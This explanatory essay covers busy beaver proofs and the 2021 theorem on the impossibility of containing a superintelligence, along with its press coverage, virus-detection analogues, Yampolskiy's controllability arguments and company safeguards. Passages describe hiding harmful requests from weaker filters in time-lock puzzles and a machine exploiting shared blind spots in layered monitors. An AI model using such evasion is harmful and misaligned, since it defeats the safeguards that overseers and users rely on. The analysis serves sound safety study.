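The winners were known only for machines with up to four states when the paper came out in 2021. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a five-state machine in 1989 that wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. Nobody had found a better one, but about 40 other machines seemed to run for ever and no one had been able to prove that they did. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state values.

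A group of volunteers, most without academic positions, determined the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which confirmed both figures for the 1989 machine. The group checked the proof with Coq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument.

There are nearly 17 trillion possible rule tables for five-state machines. The group cut these down to 181,385,789 machines by ignoring rules that a machine never reaches and treating machines as the same if they differ only in the names of their states. It then ran the machines through a series of programs called deciders, each of which can settle a large family of cases.

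Machines that stop were easy to identify, since a computer can simulate 47 million steps quickly. To prove that a machine never stops, most of the deciders look for a set of positions that includes the starting position, contains no stopping position, and has no step leading out of it. A machine that starts in such a set can never leave it, so it never stops.

All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. The Coq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

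People can settle the question for every machine of a given size, even though no single method works for all sizes. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that the problem can be decidable for a given size n, but that the algorithm needed becomes more complex as n grows.

### Six states and beyond

The values of S(n) for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. For six states, the paper gave a 2010 record of more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. Since June 2025, the record has been more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The double arrow means a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, and 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens. If N is 10↑↑8 and M is a tower of N tens, the record exceeds a tower of M tens. Writing the number out in standard notation is physically impossible, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary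 Math* (2025).

The group has to consider about 33 billion six-state machines, and 608 were still undecided on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines once. AI systems have helped settle many of the recent cases.

One of the unsolved machines, Antihydra, is equivalent to a simple puzzle. A sequence starts with 8, and each number is multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down to give the next: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. Antihydra stops if the sequence ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that it ever stops at about 1 in 10 to the power of 224 million. But nobody has proved that it runs for ever, and the puzzle resembles the Collatz conjecture, a notoriously difficult problem about a similar sequence. Following Brady's tradition, Blanchard and colleagues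 predict that no one will ever prove the value of S(6).

Machines with more states can encode more famous problems. One 25-state machine stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Eventually the usual axioms of mathematics, those of standard set theory, can no longer prove the busy beaver values. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* places this point somewhere between 6 and 215 states, assuming that set theory is sound.

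Alfonseca and colleagues infer that checking a superintelligence for harm must be harder still "from a computability point of view", because it would have far more states. But the two problems are equally hard in the paper's idealized setting, because a solution to the halting problem would solve both, and a solution to either would solve the halting problem.

The number of states is a poor measure of how hard a machine is to understand. A machine with a million states that moves one square to the right in each of them and then stops is much easier to analyse than Antihydra. The busy beaver problem is hard because it requires an answer for every machine of a given size, including the strangest ones. As CSER objected, the makers of an AI need an answer only for the machine they build. But they build today's large AI systems by training them, and training selects for good performance without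 ensuring that anyone can analyse the result.

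## How the paper was received and how it compares with other impossibility claims

Alfonseca and colleagues posted their argument as a preprint in July 2016. They submitted a revised version to the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2020, and it appeared in January 2021 in the journal's special track on AI and Society. The central proof hardly changed between the preprint and the published version, but some of the claims around it did.

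### Two versions of the paper

In the abstract of the 2016 preprint, the authors called "such containment" impossible in principle, referring to the proposals they had just mentioned. In the journal version they called "total containment" impossible, which is more accurate because the theorem only concerns a guarantee that covers every case. They kept the unqualified title, though, and in the same abstract they strengthened their description of the simulations needed for strict containment from "infeasible" to "impossible".

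The journal version also adds a passage on approximate solutions. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code, where researchers have made progress by giving up on perfect answers. This passage is the source of the claim that people would, at best, face a small but positive error rate.

The preprint had a cartoon near the end about people who cannot build an AI more powerful than their latest one and so have to trust what it says. The journal version replaces it with two references. The cartoon's point about weak overseers and strong machines is reasonable, but it plays no part in the proof, which rules out every perfect checker, however powerful.

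The technology site Motherboard covered the preprint within weeks, and IMDEA Networks (2016), coauthor Antonio Fernández Anta's institute in Madrid, reposted the article on 23 August. The article opened with the claim that a superintelligent AI would be impossible to contain. But it also warned that this was theory and no guarantee about the future, and that people might make an algorithm behave properly even if no other algorithm could predict what it would do. Alfonseca was doubtful, telling Motherboard that it would not be feasible to make sure a superintelligent AI never harmed anyone.

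### The press release

Far more people heard about the paper in 2021. On 11 January, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Cebrián and Rahwan worked, issued a press release, *Computer Scientists* (2021). Its parent organization, the Max Planck Society, published the same text as *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

The theorem rules out only a perfect general checker, but the headline is about control, which is much broader. Under the theorem, engineers could still prove that one particular superintelligence was harmless, or build one that reliably obeyed an order to shut down, and most people would call either one controlled. The headline also implies that control will fail, when the theorem shows only that it can't be guaranteed. Control may succeed every time even without a guarantee.

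The press office credited the result to "theoretical calculations", but the paper's argument is a short proof by contradiction, with no calculations about a superintelligence. The office also wrote that nobody can build the containment algorithm "in our current paradigm of computing", but the limit applies to quantum computers too, because a Turing machine can simulate them, although very slowly.

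In the release, Rahwan tried to explain the proof by saying that the containment algorithm might halt its own operations, and that people would then not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. He concluded that this would make the algorithm unusable. The real difficulty is that a checker that simulates a program may never return a result. This doesn't have to be dangerous, because if the machine stays off until the checker approves it, a checker that never returns a result has the same effect as one that rejects the machine.

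In the release, Cebrián said that some existing machines perform important tasks "without programmers fully understanding how they learned it", and he asked whether this could one day become uncontrollable and dangerous. The concern is reasonable and fits his earlier work on machine behaviour. But it has little to do with the theorem, because programmers understand every line of HaltHarm except the program they choose to put into it.

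### The news reports

Journalists mostly followed the release. TNW's *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) appeared the next day and consisted largely of quotations from the release and the abstract. ScienceAlert, in a report that Mind Matters' *Researchers* (2021) quoted, asked whether people could control a superintelligence and answered "Almost definitely not." It argued that control requires a simulation, and that people cannot simulate something they don't comprehend. This argument is weak, because anyone can run a copy of a program without understanding it. It also differs from the paper's argument, which applies equally to programs simple enough for a child to follow.

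IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a large engineering society, was more careful about control, which it said "may be theoretically impossible". The Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That's the Good News* (2021) preserves the opening of the Spectrum report. The magazine went too far on recognition when it reported that the research "quashes any hope" of detecting such an AI on the verge of its creation, because Rice's theorem does not stop anyone from testing a machine. Fernández Anta's institute, IMDEA Networks, published much the same text as the Max Planck release under a milder headline, *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

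Alfonseca clarified the result in an email interview for Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?*, writing, "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all." The headline nevertheless included "New Study Says 'No'." Even Alfonseca's statement is a little stronger than the theorem, which does not identify any machine that people would be unable to control.

Alfonseca also told Synced that people could not fully control an AI as capable as a human being, and compared this with trying to control a person in all circumstances. He said experts thought such an AI might be a century or more away, an estimate that now looks much too long. If such an AI never arrived, he added, the theorem would become "just a theoretical exercise".

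CSER wrote its reply the following month partly because of this coverage. It observed that many popular summaries presented the paper as proof that no one could design complex AI without unintended consequences. If that were true, it would make sense to cut funding for formal verification and AI safety research. CSER also blamed the paper itself for not explaining its conclusions clearly.

### Perfect virus detection

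CSER also pointed out that the core of the argument goes back to Rice in 1953. Others had already applied similar reasoning to particular kinds of bad behaviour. Motherboard mentioned a 2014 result that no algorithm can correctly predict whether another algorithm will act morally. The oldest and most instructive case is the computer virus, where people have had four decades to see what an impossibility theorem means in practice.

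Fred Cohen studied viruses as a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. In *Computer Viruses* (1984), he defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He then proved that no algorithm can identify every virus without also flagging some harmless programs.

The proof resembles the one with Flip. Suppose a perfect detector exists. A programmer writes a program that contains the detector and runs it on the program's own text. If the detector reports a virus, the program does nothing, so it is not a virus. If the detector reports no virus, the program infects whatever it can reach, so the detector is wrong either way. Like Theorem 1, this proof rules out a detector that is right about all programs, and it assumes that a virus writer can build the detector into the virus.

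Cohen saw isolation as the only way to be perfectly safe, since a virus cannot spread between computers that share nothing. But he did not expect many people to accept isolation, because they want computers in order to share programs and data. Bostrom's boxed superintelligence raises the same conflict between safety and usefulness.

In *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), David Chess and Steve White of IBM strengthened the result. They described a single virus that can rewrite part of itself as it spreads, so that every possible detector either misses some of its copies or raises false alarms. Focusing on a particular threat therefore does not necessarily remove the difficulty. However, Chess and White thought their theorem would make little immediate difference to virus detection in practice.

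Antivirus companies built a large industry without ever having a perfect detector. Their products searched files for byte patterns from known viruses, and later also looked for suspicious features and monitored programs as they ran. Operating systems restricted what each program could access, and careful owners kept backups. These methods miss some viruses and sometimes block harmless software, but people tolerate both errors.

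The comparison with computer viruses offers limited reassurance about superintelligence, because antivirus protection depends on surviving the first failure and learning from it. When a new virus got past the scanners, it damaged some computers, analysts obtained a copy, and the companies sent out an update. A virus also can't plan how to avoid the next update, although its author might.

### Yampolskiy's broader case

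Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a much larger claim than Alfonseca and colleagues. Yampolskiy, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI in any useful sense of the word. He distinguishes four senses, using a passenger who tells a driverless car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
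- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and stops at the next rest area.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders. It might drive to a gym because it has concluded that the passenger needs exercise.

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that complete explicit control is impossible. If a machine is ordered to "Disobey!", it can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. No machine can therefore carry out every order. The proof is correct, but it applies equally to a soldier, a dog or a very simple robot, and it has no bearing on orders that make sense. It does not rule out, for example, a machine that stops when someone presses a button.

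He argues against the other kinds of control mostly by accumulating results and opinions from many fields, which he takes to mean that people cannot fully predict, explain or verify what a more intelligent system does. He also describes a trade-off in which a machine that takes over more decisions may make people safer but leaves them with less control over it. This is plausible for delegated control, where people give up decisions by design, but it is not a theorem about every possible machine.

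He includes an objection of this kind in his own paper. Yudkowsky, who played the boxed AI in the experiments described above, had pointed out that the claim that friendly AI is impossible applies to every possible mind design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Humans are among the possible minds, and some of them are kind. This argument refutes strict impossibility, but it doesn't show that engineers know how to find a friendly design, and Yudkowsky thinks they don't.

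Mario Brcic and Yampolskiy surveyed impossibility theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) and sorted them by mechanism into five groups. Deductive results, such as the undecidability of the halting problem, are proved by assuming that a solution exists and deriving a contradiction. Indistinguishability results concern situations that an observer cannot tell apart, and inductive results concern the limits of generalizing from examples. Trade-off results show that a system cannot have all of several desirable properties, and intractability results concern problems whose solutions exist but take too much time or memory.

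Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem belongs to the deductive group. Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that results of this type rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also found that some impossibility theorems are too specific to apply widely, or rest on unstated assumptions. Some readers have drawn a stronger conclusion from Yampolskiy's work. An opinion article in Scientific American, citing his 2022 paper, said "We now know there is no solution" to the control problem, although nobody has proved this.

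### When the guard is weaker than the machine

The 2026 theorems discussed earlier, on complex behaviours and self-modifying machines, also concern methods that must work for an unlimited range of systems. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball, Gluch and colleagues, is closer to how companies protect their products. It studies filters, which are separate programs that examine a user's message before it reaches a language model or the model's answer before it reaches the user.

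A filter has to use less computing than the model it protects, so an attacker can hide a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. One example is what cryptographers call a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working together. The message looks ordinary unless the puzzle is solved, so the filter can't detect the request that the model goes on to read.

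Ball and colleagues proved that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful messages from harmless ones. They also found a setting in which filtering the model's answers is intractable. The proofs assume, as most internet security does, that certain problems in cryptography are hard. They do not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, and a weaker filter can still stop the harmful messages if it also blocks harmless ones that look the same. The proofs also do not cover safeguards inside the model, where the group concluded some of the protection has to be.

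In one respect, this result is more relevant to superintelligence than the halting problem is. It applies to programs that always finish, and the difficulty comes from the gap in power between the guard and the machine. That gap, which was also the subject of the 2016 cartoon, would presumably be very large if people or weaker AI systems had to supervise a superintelligence.

### Containment as companies practise it

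AI companies use the word "contain" for something much less ambitious than total containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth", in which several safeguards back one another up. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments with restricted access to anything outside. When its own staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For models released to the public, it adds protection against misuse. The safeguards include monitoring and blocking, and the company has procedures for responding to incidents and disclosing them.

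In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal does not require the function Harm, and OpenAI does not claim certainty.

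Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose that three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in a hundred. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same action only once in a million. If they share the same blind spot, the combined rate is still one in a hundred. A machine that looked for blind spots would push the combined rate towards one in a hundred, and a company could not use a theorem about halting to calculate how far.

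### A reason not to build it?

Some people have concluded from arguments like these that nobody should build a superintelligence. Yampolskiy wrote in 2012, in a passage that Alfonseca and colleagues quote, that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances". A 2023 essay in Nautilus argued that people will not be able to anticipate a far more intelligent entity's plans, and that with so much at stake, before going ahead they need a good answer on whether to trust it.

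The case depends on how large and permanent the loss could be. Societies tolerate imperfect virus scanners and aircraft because they can recover from a failure. They could not recover from a superintelligence that killed everyone, and even a very low error rate would add up. With a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each time a checker approves an action, a million independent approvals would bring the chance of at least one catastrophe to about 63%. If no general method can remove that risk, it is reasonable to ask the builders to show that their particular machine is safe, rather than ask critics to prove that it is dangerous, and to stop the builders if they can't.

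The theorem supports only one step of this reasoning, that there is no general method. The argument also needs at least a rough error rate for a given machine, and the theorem has no bearing on whether that rate would be one in ten or one in a trillion. People who oppose building superintelligence can also make their case without undecidability. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such a machine to the chess program Stockfish. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win. Similarly, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be dangerous because it would probably achieve them.

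The chess comparison also supports the other side, because it shows that people can sometimes predict an outcome without simulating each step. If engineers could give a machine the right goals, they might have good reason to expect a good outcome without knowing how the machine would achieve it. Whether they can is an open question in alignment research, and Theorem 1 does not settle it.

The paper itself supports those who think the theorem rules out only perfect guarantees. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app will not set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war. People open apps anyway, confident "for all practical purposes" that this will not happen. The theorem applies equally to phone apps and superintelligence, so it cannot by itself justify accepting one and forbidding the other.

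Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that people could justifiably have the same practical confidence in a superintelligence, partly because machines that learn are harder to predict. They acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle this question. Confidence in apps comes from long experience with billions of programs, hardly any of which were built to deceive their users. Nobody has comparable experience with a machine more capable than its makers, and people could gain it only while such a machine was running.
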